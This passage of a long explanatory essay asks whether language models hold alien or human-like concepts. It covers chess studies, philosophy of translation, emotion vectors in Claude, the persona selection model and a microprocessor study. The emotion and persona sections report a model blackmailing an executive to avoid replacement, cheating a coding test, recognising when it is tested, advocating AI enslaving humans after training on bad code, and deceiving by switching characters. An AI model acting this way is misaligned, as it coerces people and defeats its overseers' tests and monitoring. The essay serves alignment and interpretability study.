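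From these small numbers, Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. Eight gains and two losses that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles must vary enough between concepts to give a standard error of at least about 0.3. As a cruder check, if the scores for the ten concepts that changed had each been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen by chance about 5 per cent of the time.

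The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. Some of the pupil networks studied random positions as a control, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. A player who has just seen a dozen strange, quiet moves may start looking for more of them, and would then do better without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that players at this level already search for moves that aren't obvious. That is plausible, but a control group would have been more convincing. Each player also had a different set of concepts, so no result has been repeated, and the second batch of puzzles may have been easier by chance. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

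If the players did learn something, it was not alien in the strongest sense. Strong players already know the ideas behind the bishop puzzle (provoking a weakness, improving a piece, sacrificing for a later gain), but the combination surprised them. One grandmaster called a similar idea useful but "not natural". Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn early which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero applies them more freely. For example, it gives less weight to the value of the pieces and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other.

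Other evidence also suggests a large overlap. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's activations, although it had learned without human games. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". The drop shows that the human concepts became harder to read, but not what replaced them. Deep layers have to produce a move, and information about the centre may no longer be useful once the network has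 used it.

In the chess study, Schut and colleagues could not say exactly what the puzzles for a given concept had in common. They offered rough descriptions and warned that these might miss something. People may therefore be able to learn a machine's concept from examples before anyone can define it.

### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues are looking for something further from human thought. They call a distinction that is alien in the strongest sense a "xeno-representation", and they give a five-step formal argument that there is room for such distinctions.

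1. At any moment a layer of the network is in some state, which is a list of activations.
2. Any property of the layer, such as "the text is about Paris", divides the possible states into those that have it and those that don't. So a property can be treated as a set of states, and any set of states, however arbitrary, counts as a property.
3. A description is a finite string of symbols. All such strings can be put in one endless numbered list, with the shortest first and strings of equal length in alphabetical order. Mathematicians call a collection that fits on such a list countable.
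4. If the activations can vary continuously, there are infinitely many states. The mathematician Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the sets one can form from infinitely many things do not fit on any numbered list.
5. So some properties have no finite description.

Cantor's proof starts with an endless sequence of states s₁, s₂, s₃, … and a numbered list of descriptions d₁, d₂, d₃, …. It then defines a new property D that contains s₁ exactly when d₁ leaves it out, s₂ exactly when d₂ leaves it out, and so on. D differs from every description on at least one state, so none of them describes it.

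The last paragraph describes D, but in a richer language than the one in which D can't be described. It refers to what every description in the original language picks out, and no consistent language can do this for itself. The richer language will have indescribable properties of its own. The proof therefore holds for any one language, but a property that can't be described in one language may be describable in another.

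The proof is sound, but it uses no fact about neural networks. A human brain also has uncountably many properties, nearly all of them indescribable, and so does a river if we treat its depth and speed as continuous. Having such properties doesn't mean that a river thinks in ways we can't follow, so the proof gives us no reason to think that models are stranger than we are.

Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that real networks have only finitely many states, because computers store each activation with limited precision. With N states there are 2ᴺ properties, and in principle one could describe any of them by listing the states that have it. They therefore claim instead that most of these descriptions would be impossibly long. That is true, but it is also true of very simple things. Ten light switches have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, a number with 309 digits. The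 number of possible texts of up to 100 characters, using 30 symbols, has only 148 digits, so nearly all the properties of ten light switches have no description that short.

The count also includes far more distinctions than a network could use. A real network draws any distinction with a finite program and a finite set of stored weights, which together are a finite description of that distinction. The description may run to billions of numbers, and a person could read them all without learning what the distinction was about. But the difficulty then is understanding a description that exists, and counting descriptions does not show how many of them people can understand.

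Pierucci and colleagues concede that experiments would have to show whether trained models use any such distinctions. They add that an arbitrary set of states need not match anything the network tracks, and they expect a large overlap between what it does track and human concepts.

They also ask why researchers keep finding familiar concepts inside models if so many unfamiliar ones are possible, and answer that most methods can find only familiar ones. For example, before training a probe for truthfulness, someone must label sentences as true or false, so the probe can only find a distinction that people already draw. This is a fair criticism of the evidence for human-like concepts, but it isn't evidence for alien ones, because these methods would give the same results if models had only human concepts.

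### Finding a pattern without knowing what it means

To get around the problem, Pierucci and colleagues separate locating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers have located a representation when they can say where it is in the network, predict when it will be active, and change it with consistent effects on the model's behavior. They have interpreted it when they can say what distinction it stands for. Similarly, biologists can describe how sperm whale calls vary in rhythm and tempo and how their parts combine, but they don't know what most of the calls are for.

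The experiments they propose start from patterns in the network and leave human labels until last. Researchers would look for a pattern that recurs across many different texts, then steer the model with it and measure what changes. In their notation, an intervention matters if

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

Here Z is the internal pattern, z is its ordinary value, δ is the amount added, and Y is some measurable result. "Do" means that the experimenter sets the value rather than waiting for it to occur. Y need not be meaningful. It could be the chance that the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter "a".

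Adding almost any large pattern to a network's activations disturbs its output, so the researchers would also add random patterns of the same size and check that these do not have the same effect as the candidate. They would choose candidates on one set of texts and test them on another, because searching through enough patterns will turn up some striking coincidences. They could also map which other patterns lie close to a candidate. They would try to name the candidate only after these steps, and it would look promising if people kept giving it different names while its effects stayed the same.

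No one has yet found a xeno-representation in this way, and all of Pierucci and colleagues' examples are hypothetical. One is a single pattern that is active for a deceptive promise, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a musical cadence that ends on a different chord from the one listeners expect. People would call this a broken expectation, but the pattern might represent something more exact. Another example is the point halfway between a model's pattern for love and its pattern for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about what mathematical systems can prove about themselves. This midpoint always exists as a list of numbers, but it would be interesting only if the model behaved in a stable and distinctive way there.

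At least one item in their catalogue doesn't meet their own definition. They imagine a pattern that makes distant words share a certain spelling, and add that people could describe it completely. Such a pattern would be odd, but it wouldn't be beyond human concepts.

The proposed experiments could show that a pattern is real and that the model uses it, but they would be much weaker evidence that people could never understand it. A pattern may lack a name because nobody has studied it for long, or because it mixes several ordinary features that share the same neurons, as superposition allows. Methods that turn activations into text would not show whether people could understand a pattern, because they produce some English for every one.

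The chess study suggests a better test, in which researchers could show people many texts where a pattern is active and many where it isn't, then ask them to sort new ones. If people sorted well, that would show humans can learn the distinction, even if it has no name. If they failed after long practice, while another network learned the distinction from the same examples, the case for an alien concept would be stronger, though people might still have needed more practice or better teaching.

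### Whether an untranslatable mind makes sense

Some philosophers doubt that there could be anything for such experiments to find. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) argued against the view that people in other cultures, or scientists separated from us by a scientific revolution, might organise experience with concepts that have no counterpart in ours. He observed that people who hold this view explain the foreign concepts in their own language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf thought Hopi, a Native American language, could not be "calibrated" with English, yet he used English to convey what Hopi sentences mean.

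Davidson assumes that having a system of concepts means having a language, and that two languages express the same system if each can be translated into the other. A wholly alien system would then be a language we could not translate at all. He considers whether it could still count as a language because it organises the world. Organising a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it, so a language that organises the world must also sort particular things. If we can tell which things it sorts, we can begin to translate it.

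Another answer is that the language fits the evidence. Davidson replies that a theory that fits all possible evidence is a true theory, so the alien system would have to be "largely true but not translatable". He doubts that we can make sense of this, because we understand truth in a foreign language only through translation. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, and we have to translate the sentence to state that condition.

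Davidson questions whether small differences between languages could add up to a total one. In his example, we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but Plutonian cannot be translated into English. He asks how we would know that a Saturnian was translating anything. We would have only our own translation of what the Saturnian told us, and good reason to start doubting it.

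*In defence of a Dogma* (2004) disputes the step from languages to concepts, using counterexamples constructed from Davidson's own work. It argues that there could be alternative systems of concepts even if every language could be translated.

Even if Davidson is right about total failure of translation, his argument does little to weaken the claim by Pierucci and colleagues that some of a model's distinctions are beyond us, because they claim only a partial failure. Davidson allows that one language may have a simple word that nothing in another language matches. We can recognise the gap because we can translate the words around it. Language models converse in English, so we share plenty of ground with them.

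Davidson's argument about partial failure is more relevant. Suppose a companion watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl" (both are two-masted boats, with the rear mast in a slightly different place). He may have misjudged the boat, or he may use the word differently from you. You assume that most of his beliefs are sensible and choose the reading that fits. Davidson thinks that, in general, no evidence can settle the choice, so there is no sharp line between having different concepts and having different beliefs. Similarly, in the middle-colour puzzle, Claude may have had a strange concept of the middle, or an ordinary one and a mistaken belief about what the puzzle required.

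Davidson was considering a listener who knows only which sentences a speaker accepts. Researchers can also look inside a model and see whether one pattern plays the same role in hundreds of unrelated tasks. They still have to decide what the pattern means, but they have more evidence than Davidson's listener had.

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that reality can extend beyond what humans are able to think about. He was replying to Davidson, whose work he took to imply the opposite. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) sets out the argument. People whose mental age stayed at nine throughout their lives could never understand some truths that we understand, however well we taught them. Similarly, there might be beings who understand things that we never could. We can state this possibility because a general idea such as "something exists" applies even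 to things for which we have no specific concept.

Edward objects that Nagel's comparison between adults and nine-year-olds explains why we find it natural to believe in truths beyond us, but does not answer philosophers' reasons for denying that such truths exist. Similarly, explaining why people believe in free will does not answer someone who denies it. This is a fair objection to Nagel's way of arguing with Davidson. But adults and nine-year-olds share most of a language, so the comparison describes a partial failure of understanding. Davidson's argument concerns wholly untranslatable languages and does not rule out partial failures.

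Edward's own example fits the present question better. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign, and the other player explains that checkmate was four moves away. The explanation uses only ideas the child already has, such as king and move. The players go through it on the board, but the child still can't follow it and, we may suppose, never will. *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist* offers a similar way to reconcile the two philosophers. Perhaps every truth can be stated in our language, as Davidson thought, but we are unable to understand some of those statements, as Nagel thought.

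People who study a neural network may be in the child's position. Each step of the network's arithmetic is easy to understand, but nobody can follow billions of steps and understand what they do together. If this is why a pattern is hard to interpret, the remedy is to break the explanation into parts that a person can follow, perhaps with another machine's help. If the pattern represented something no human could understand, people could follow each part of the explanation and still not understand the whole.

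## Emotion features in Claude and the case for human-like minds

Researchers keep finding human concepts in language models, and nobody has yet found a concept in one that people could not learn. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports patterns of activation for fear, joy, desperation and many other emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. Changing these patterns made the model blackmail someone more or less often in a test. Other work from Anthropic proposes that a network might contain such patterns because it has learned to play a human-like character, the chatbot. If that is right, ordinary psychology should predict much of what AI systems do, unless a less human-like agent is playing the character.

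### Finding an emotion in the activations

The team began with 171 English words for emotions. For each word they had Claude write 1,200 one-paragraph stories about a character who felt that way, 12 on each of 100 topics. They banned the word itself and its direct synonyms, so a story about desperation had to convey it through what the character did, thought and said. They then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations from the fiftieth token onwards, by which point the emotion should have been apparent. The vector for an emotion e is

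vₑ = (average activation over stories about e) − (average activation over all the emotions)

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction. The team also removed the main directions in which the activations varied across emotionally neutral conversations, since these presumably had little to do with emotion.

When Sofroniew and colleagues ran the model on a large body of other text, each vector was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. To check that the vectors responded to meaning and not just to emotional words, they varied only the dose in a message from a user who feels great after taking Tylenol (paracetamol) and wants help getting more. When the dose was a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, although the user still sounded cheerful.

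The two dimensions along which the vectors differ most also resemble the two that psychologists have long used to describe human emotion. The first separates pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones and has a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of the same words. The second separates intense emotions from quiet ones, with a correlation of 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues don't draw strong conclusions from the match, because a much simpler program that represents words by how people use them might produce it too.

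### Blackmail and cheating

Steering gives stronger evidence. In one test, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from company emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. In another test, the model has to write a program that adds up lists of numbers faster than is realistically possible. The test lists rise in equal steps, so the model can pass with a formula that would give wrong totals for other lists.

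The team added or subtracted a vector at 5 per cent of the activations' typical size and counted how often the model blackmailed Kyle or used the formula.

| Steering | Blackmail (%) | Cheating on the program (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 30 |
| Towards "desperate" | 72 | 100 |
| Away from "calm" | 66 | 100 |
| Away from "desperate" | 0 | 0 |
| Towards "calm" | 0 | 0 |

General disruption to the model would not explain these results, because opposite changes had opposite effects. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" also made blackmail rarer, so unpleasant emotion in general was not the cause. Some of the details are recognisably human. A little anger increased blackmail, but a lot made the model tell the whole company about the affair, which gave up its leverage over Kyle. Reducing nervousness made the model blackmail more often and show few moral qualms.

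The blackmail figures come from an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The finished version was too aware of being in a test to blackmail anyone in this scenario. The figures show what the vectors can do, but they are a poor guide to how often Claude would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

On the programming task, steering towards desperation made the model cheat, but the transcript read as methodical work with no visible sign of emotion. A monitor tracking the desperation vector might have raised an alarm. However, concluding from an active vector that the model is desperate would be a reverse inference, and a later section examines the problems with that kind of reasoning.

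### No lasting mood, and no proof of feeling

A person who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues found no such lasting state in Claude. Its emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text and the words about to follow. When an overexcited user wrote to Claude and got a measured reply, the "calm" vector was inactive during the message and active during the reply. The model also uses the same vectors for the assistant, the user and characters in stories. It has separate patterns for the emotions of the current speaker and those of the other party, but none specific to Claude.

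The assistant can still seem to have a steady mood, because attention lets the network retrieve an emotion from earlier text when it becomes relevant. The team also looked for a lasting state by training a probe on conversations in which characters hid their emotions or talked about something else. The probe identified the correct emotion out of 15 for 76 per cent of the hidden ones. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training conversations. A lasting state may exist in a form that these methods miss.

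This evidence also does not show that Claude feels anything. A network could represent desperation and choose the words of a desperate character without being in distress. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean behaviour modelled on that of emotional people and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. They do not address whether a language model could have experiences. Claude has no racing heart or stress hormones, which some theorists regard as the basis of emotion, and it learned its emotion concepts from text rather than inheriting them through evolution.

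*What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's account of a talk by Anthropic's Chris Olah, goes further and concludes from the failure to find a lasting mood that the model has no feelings of its own. That doesn't follow, because the search might have missed a lasting state, and we don't know that a feeling has to last.

### A character that training selects

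In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a general explanation for findings like these. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a network learns to predict human writing, and by doing so it learns to enact many characters, including real people and fictional heroes, villains and robots. Later training selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. People who talk to Claude are mainly talking to this character. Marks and colleagues think it is risky to credit the network itself with beliefs and goals, but sensible to credit the Assistant with them, as readers do with characters in a novel.

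Claude sometimes behaves like a character drawn from human writing. When explaining why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about its secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock ambition of rogue AI in stories. Its later training seems unlikely to have rewarded that goal.

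Some evidence comes from the networks' internal activity, where Lu and colleagues found a direction that tracks how strongly a model is enacting the Assistant. This direction already exists before the later training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is always consistent or that the network always stays in character. They attribute some very inhuman mistakes, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to the network trying and failing to portray a competent character. That may well be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, since almost any odd behaviour could be explained the same way.

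### What bad code implies about its author

The best test so far comes from a surprising 2025 experiment, in which Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on 6,000 pieces of code. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, every piece had a security flaw that the user was not warned about. Scimex's *AIs behaving badly* reports that the trained model wrote insecure code 80 per cent of the time. It also gave bad answers to 20 per cent of unrelated questions, compared with none for the original model. For example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans, and it sometimes gave violent advice. Betley and colleagues called this "emergent misalignment".

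*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The second control is especially useful because the code still had flaws, but there was an innocent reason for writing them.

The Persona Selection Model explains the difference by treating each training example as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. In the notation of probability,

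P(character | example) ∝ P(character) × P(example | character)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network starts out 90 per cent confident that the Assistant is a careful programmer, 9 per cent that it is a sloppy one and 1 per cent that it is a saboteur. A careful programmer would slip in a serious flaw 0.1 per cent of the time, a sloppy one 5 per cent and a saboteur 50 per cent. Multiplying gives 0.0009, 0.0045 and 0.005. After one flawed example, the saboteur is already the likeliest of the three, at 48 per cent, and after two it reaches 92 per cent. A saboteur would probably also give harmful advice about other things. But if the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would have supplied it, and the example would reveal almost nothing about which one was writing.

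In a forum discussion of *the persona selection model*, one commenter objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily, because most people who write insecure code mean well and don't know any better. In the example above, if sloppy programmers added such flaws as often as saboteurs do, they would remain nine times as likely as saboteurs no matter how many examples the network saw, and the theory would predict no general malice. One of the post's authors replied that the flaws in the training data look deliberate, and estimated that in about a sixth of the examples, the code gives every user full access to a file for no reason.

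The commenter conceded that a related experiment is harder to explain away. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as though it were the nineteenth century, saying, for instance, that the United States had 38 states. Still, the commenter was right to ask for predictions made in advance, because nobody has measured the probabilities that the theory depends on.

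### The villains already in the network

If training selects an existing character, the misbehaving model should contain signs of that character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, found such signs by comparing GPT-4o before and after training that made it misbehave. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. The feature that best steered the original model towards bad behaviour was most active, in pretraining text, on quotations from morally questionable characters. Suppressing this feature, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, made a misaligned model behave better.

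Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four openly available models. Steering a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. The training that caused misalignment had also weakened features connected with safety and with being an assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that strengthening some of the weakened features restored good behaviour, but many of the most effective ones caused little bad behaviour when suppressed in the original model.

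These experiments support the theory's central claim, because the features existed before the bad training and changing them changed the behaviour. But Vetter and colleagues also found that text on a relevant subject was not enough to cause misalignment. The structure of the responses, or phrasing typical of a language model, mattered too. This is hard to explain if training works only through what the words imply about a character's morals. Perhaps the familiar style helps the network recognise the words as the Assistant's.

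Bad training may also damage the network's ability to play different characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. GPT-4.1's alignment score fell from 93 out of 100 to 42 after the insecure code but was 94 after the secure code. They also had each model answer a questionnaire about morality as 100 different characters, using a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19 per cent of its answers before training, 48 per cent after secure code and 73 per cent after insecure code.

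Inside one Qwen model, Costa and Vicente measured how many directions the activations used to distinguish 1,000 characters:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. PR is 10 if the characters vary equally along ten directions, and close to 1 if nearly all the variation lies along one. PR was lower after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, most clearly in the last layers. Insecure code did not measurably reduce the models' general knowledge, so it had not simply made them worse at everything. But some of the damage came from further training of any kind. A character's repeated answers became 75 per cent less consistent after insecure code and 60 per cent less consistent after secure code. A network could both switch to a darker character and lose some of its range.

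### Who is playing the Assistant

A network might contain a detailed human-like character and still have aims of its own. People often illustrate this possibility with a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a friendly mask. The mask is the Assistant and the monster is the network, which plays the Assistant for reasons we may not be able to understand. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison to an actress is similar, except that an actress is human. On the shoggoth view, the network could stop playing the Assistant in a situation unlike any in its training, and knowing the Assistant's character would not help us predict what the network would do.

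At the other extreme, the network runs characters the way a computer's operating system runs programs, and only the characters have goals. Dangerous behaviour should then come from traits we would recognise, such as ambition or resentment, and giving the Assistant a good character would make the system much safer.

Marks and colleagues describe several positions in between. On the "router" view, later training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which character the network plays. If a company trained a model to keep people talking, the mechanism might switch characters whenever a user lost interest. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters cared about it. The same mechanism could deceive people without any character lying. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, and its developers train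 it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. Alice could learn to lie, or the network could switch whenever the Games came up to Bob, who really doesn't know about them.

Alternatively, another human-like character might be playing the Assistant, as an actor plays Hamlet, and might distort the part to suit itself. Or the network might be generating a story in which a decent assistant slowly becomes corrupt. The assistant would not be planning this, so examining its intentions would not reveal the danger.

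In an experiment that bears on these views, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised to flip a coin. Heads meant a pleasant probability problem, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 variants, the model as it was before its later training typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

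The Assistant's preferences therefore affected text that the Assistant was not writing, which counts against the view that the network only predicts what would plausibly come next. But people who hold the shoggoth view can argue that the network itself acquired the preference, while people who hold the operating system view can argue that the Assistant's traits spread to other characters.

Claude's behavior outside conversations also counts against a strong shoggoth. There, Claude models mostly behave like networks that have had only pretraining and show little sign of stable goals. For example, when the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it continued the text as though it were part of a computer file. This evidence is fairly weak, since an agent that hid its goals, or pursued them only in conversations, might do the same.

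### Telling the views apart

Two systems with different aims can behave identically in nearly every ordinary situation. *from personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* argues that researchers therefore need evidence from inside the models and from experiments for which rival explanations predict different results. A commenter on *the persona selection model* suggested one such experiment, in which researchers would train a probe on cases where the Assistant lies, then test it on a model that deceives by switching from Alice to Bob. If the probe failed, it would show that detecting a lying character is not enough to detect a deceptive system.

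Researchers could test for a shoggoth by looking for a goal that stays the same when the character changes. They would steer a model away from the Assistant and towards a range of other characters, then check whether one internal pattern kept pushing all of them towards the same outcome. If the operating-system view is right, the goals should change with the characters. A persistent goal would be evidence for a shoggoth or a router, and researchers could distinguish the two by how flexibly the system pursued that goal in unfamiliar situations. Failing to find a persistent goal would be less informative, because nobody knows what an alien goal would look like in the activations.

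The answer may also change as training changes. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, can produce goal-directed behaviour from scratch. AlphaZero, for example, became a formidable player without human characters to imitate. Marks and colleagues think that much more of this training could make language models less like characters, although they noticed no such trend in 2025, when companies greatly expanded it.

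Even without a hidden agent, a mind with human-like parts could be alien as a whole. Claude's emotion vectors are a modest example. They represent familiar concepts and affect behaviour in familiar ways, but the same vectors apply to everyone in the conversation, and none of them has to persist. One forum commenter guessed that a language model trained on the writing of an alien civilisation would have more in common with our language models than ours have with us, because both would write whole computer programs in one go without getting tired and begin each session with no memory of the last. Another replied that the training text matters more, since a model trained only on Klingon writing could not predict how a human would respond to a moral dilemma. The two commenters seem to be describing different things, since a system can have human concepts and still exist and work in a very inhuman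 way.

The Assistant could also become alien gradually. Marks and colleagues compare the character to the forelimb of an early vertebrate, which evolution adapted for many purposes while keeping the same basic bones. Heavy training might reshape the character until it resembled nobody in the original text, even though every part of it derived from something human.

How much of a network is human-like remains uncertain, partly because of the methods researchers use. Sofroniew and colleagues started with English words for emotions, the kind of method that Pierucci and colleagues say will mostly find familiar concepts. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 1 per cent of features were new after the later training, but they warn that the features a network keeps from pretraining may be the easiest to interpret. A better measure would be how well the human-like parts predict behaviour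 in untested situations. If a model's emotions and character traits predicted nearly everything it did there, little of its behaviour would be left for an alien mind, or shoggoth, to explain.

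## A computer chip studied as if it were a brain

No engineer designed the parts of a language model's network, so nobody can check a claim about a fear pattern or a hidden villain in it against a blueprint. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains. One way to test their methods is to try them on a machine that people already understand completely.

The idea began as a joke about biology. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined his fellow biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred parts, knowing only that it is a box that should play music. They buy many identical working radios and remove the parts one at a time. Somebody finds a wire whose loss silences the music, sees that it connects a long metal rod to everything else, and names the rod the Most Important Component. A rival then shows that some radios play without the rod but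 need an object made of graphite. After a heated controversy, a third researcher discovers a switch that determines which of the two the radio needs. (Anyone who knows radios will recognise two aerials and the switch between wavebands.)

The biologists can replace a part that looks burnt, but their catalogue won't help if several parts are slightly out of tune, because the tuning doesn't show in how the parts look or connect. Lazebnik thought the biologists lacked a precise, quantitative language like the one engineers use for circuits.

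### A chip with a known answer

The brain researchers Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out a serious version of this test on the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical form, in an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had already dissolved the casing of some of these chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect. The enthusiasts' simulation was accurate enough to run real games, and it gave Jonas and Kording the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

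The researchers studied three "behaviours", the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They simulated ten seconds of each, but nobody played, because the simulation was too slow and had no working controls.

Engineers can explain how such a chip works in a few sentences. It reads an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts on and off. Registers hold one number each, and an arithmetic unit adds and subtracts. Inside that unit, each adder takes one binary digit from each of two numbers, plus any carry from the column to the right. It outputs a 1 if one or three of these digits are 1, and carries a 1 to the next column if at least two are. A few logic gates make an adder, and a few transistors make a gate. A good method for studying the chip should recover at least part of this explanation.

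Jonas and Kording first studied the chip's wiring. Neuroscientists hope to map every connection in a brain, and Jonas and Kording already had a complete map of the chip's connections. In the region around three registers, they grouped transistors that had similar connections, using their method from *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014). One group stored information in time with the chip's clock. Two others mostly turned 1s into 0s and 0s into 1s, and another controlled when the registers exchanged data with a shared set of wires.

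An engineer would recognise these groups, and the 2014 paper presents them as a success. Three years later Jonas and Kording called the same result only "superficially impressive". The chip has one physical type of transistor, so the groups reflect positions in a circuit but don't reveal what it computes. Similarly, biologists have had a complete wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986 but still cannot fully explain how it turns sensation into behaviour, as Seol (2026) points out in *The Giant Hippocampus*.

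### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording then imitated brain damage. They disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each permanently on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share of the chip (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45 |
| One | 186 | 5 |
| Two | 200 | 6 |
| All three | 1,560 | 44 |

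(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

The designers of the 6502 can't have built any part of it to run Donkey Kong, because the chip went on sale six years before the game came out. But if damage to one spot in a brain abolished one ability and spared two others, a neurologist might well conclude that the spot specialised in the lost ability. By the same reasoning, some of the 186 transistors that stopped a single game would be specialised for Donkey Kong.

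A hypothetical example shows how a general part can look specialised. In binary, 1 + 2 is 01 + 10, which needs no carrying. But 1 + 1 is 01 + 01, and the right-hand column has to carry a 1 to give 10, which is 2. If a damaged transistor holds that carry at 0, the chip will still compute 1 + 2 as 3, but it will compute 1 + 1 as 0. If Donkey Kong adds 1 and 1 while starting up and the other games add only 1 and 2, then only Donkey Kong will fail, even though the transistor would carry for any program.

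Whether a transistor looks specialised also depends on which games the experimenter tries. With only two games, disabling any one of about 257 transistors would have stopped one game but not the other. This figure is calculated from the published counts and averaged over the three possible pairs of games. Disabling about 133 of these transistors, just over half, also stopped the third game. A fourth game would presumably have done the same for some of the 186 transistors that seemed to matter to only one of the three.

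The 1,565 transistors whose loss had no effect may still be vital later in a game or to some other program.

### Brain-like signals from a chip

Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning curve, a graph of how often it fires against some property of what the animal sees. Jonas and Kording treated a transistor switching on as a neuron firing, and plotted how often this happened against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to particular levels of brightness, yet none of the five they illustrate is directly related to brightness. The tuning probably arises because different stages of a game use different circuits. If a dark scene happens to use a certain circuit, that circuit will appear tuned to darkness.

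They also examined 64 transistors as a group. Most pairs switched almost independently, but the whole group did not behave like 64 independent parts. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in brains and often treat it as a clue to how neurons interact.

To imitate fMRI and other recordings that combine the activity of many cells, Jonas and Kording averaged the switching of neighbouring transistors. The averages had rhythms that varied by region, and their mix of fast and slow rhythms resembled a brain's. Some neuroscientists think such rhythms help brain regions communicate. On the chip, the rhythms are by-products of the computation and reveal little about how information flows.

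The next method tests which region drives which. It compares two forecasts of the activity Y in one region. The first uses only Y's own past, and the second adds the past of another region, X:

Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + a₂Y(t−2) + … + error

Y(t) = c₁Y(t−1) + c₂Y(t−2) + … + b₁X(t−1) + b₂X(t−2) + … + error

X is said to "Granger-cause" Y, after the economist Clive Granger, if adding X's past to Y's own past reliably improves forecasts of Y. Some of the test's results for the chip were right. For example, the decoder does affect the registers, and the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. Collins's *In Search of Donkey Kong* identifies two results that were wrong. In Donkey Kong, two parts of the decoder seemed to communicate, although they work independently. In Pitfall, the accumulator seemed to have no effect on the registers, although it does.

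A shared cause can produce the first kind of error. A lightning flash helps to predict thunder but doesn't cause it, because the electrical discharge causes both. Likewise, the two parts of the decoder may have been responding to the same instructions.

Finally, Jonas and Kording tried to reduce all the activity to a few patterns. They recorded 3,510 transistors over 100,000 time steps, which makes a table X of 351 million numbers, and approximated it as

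X ≈ WH

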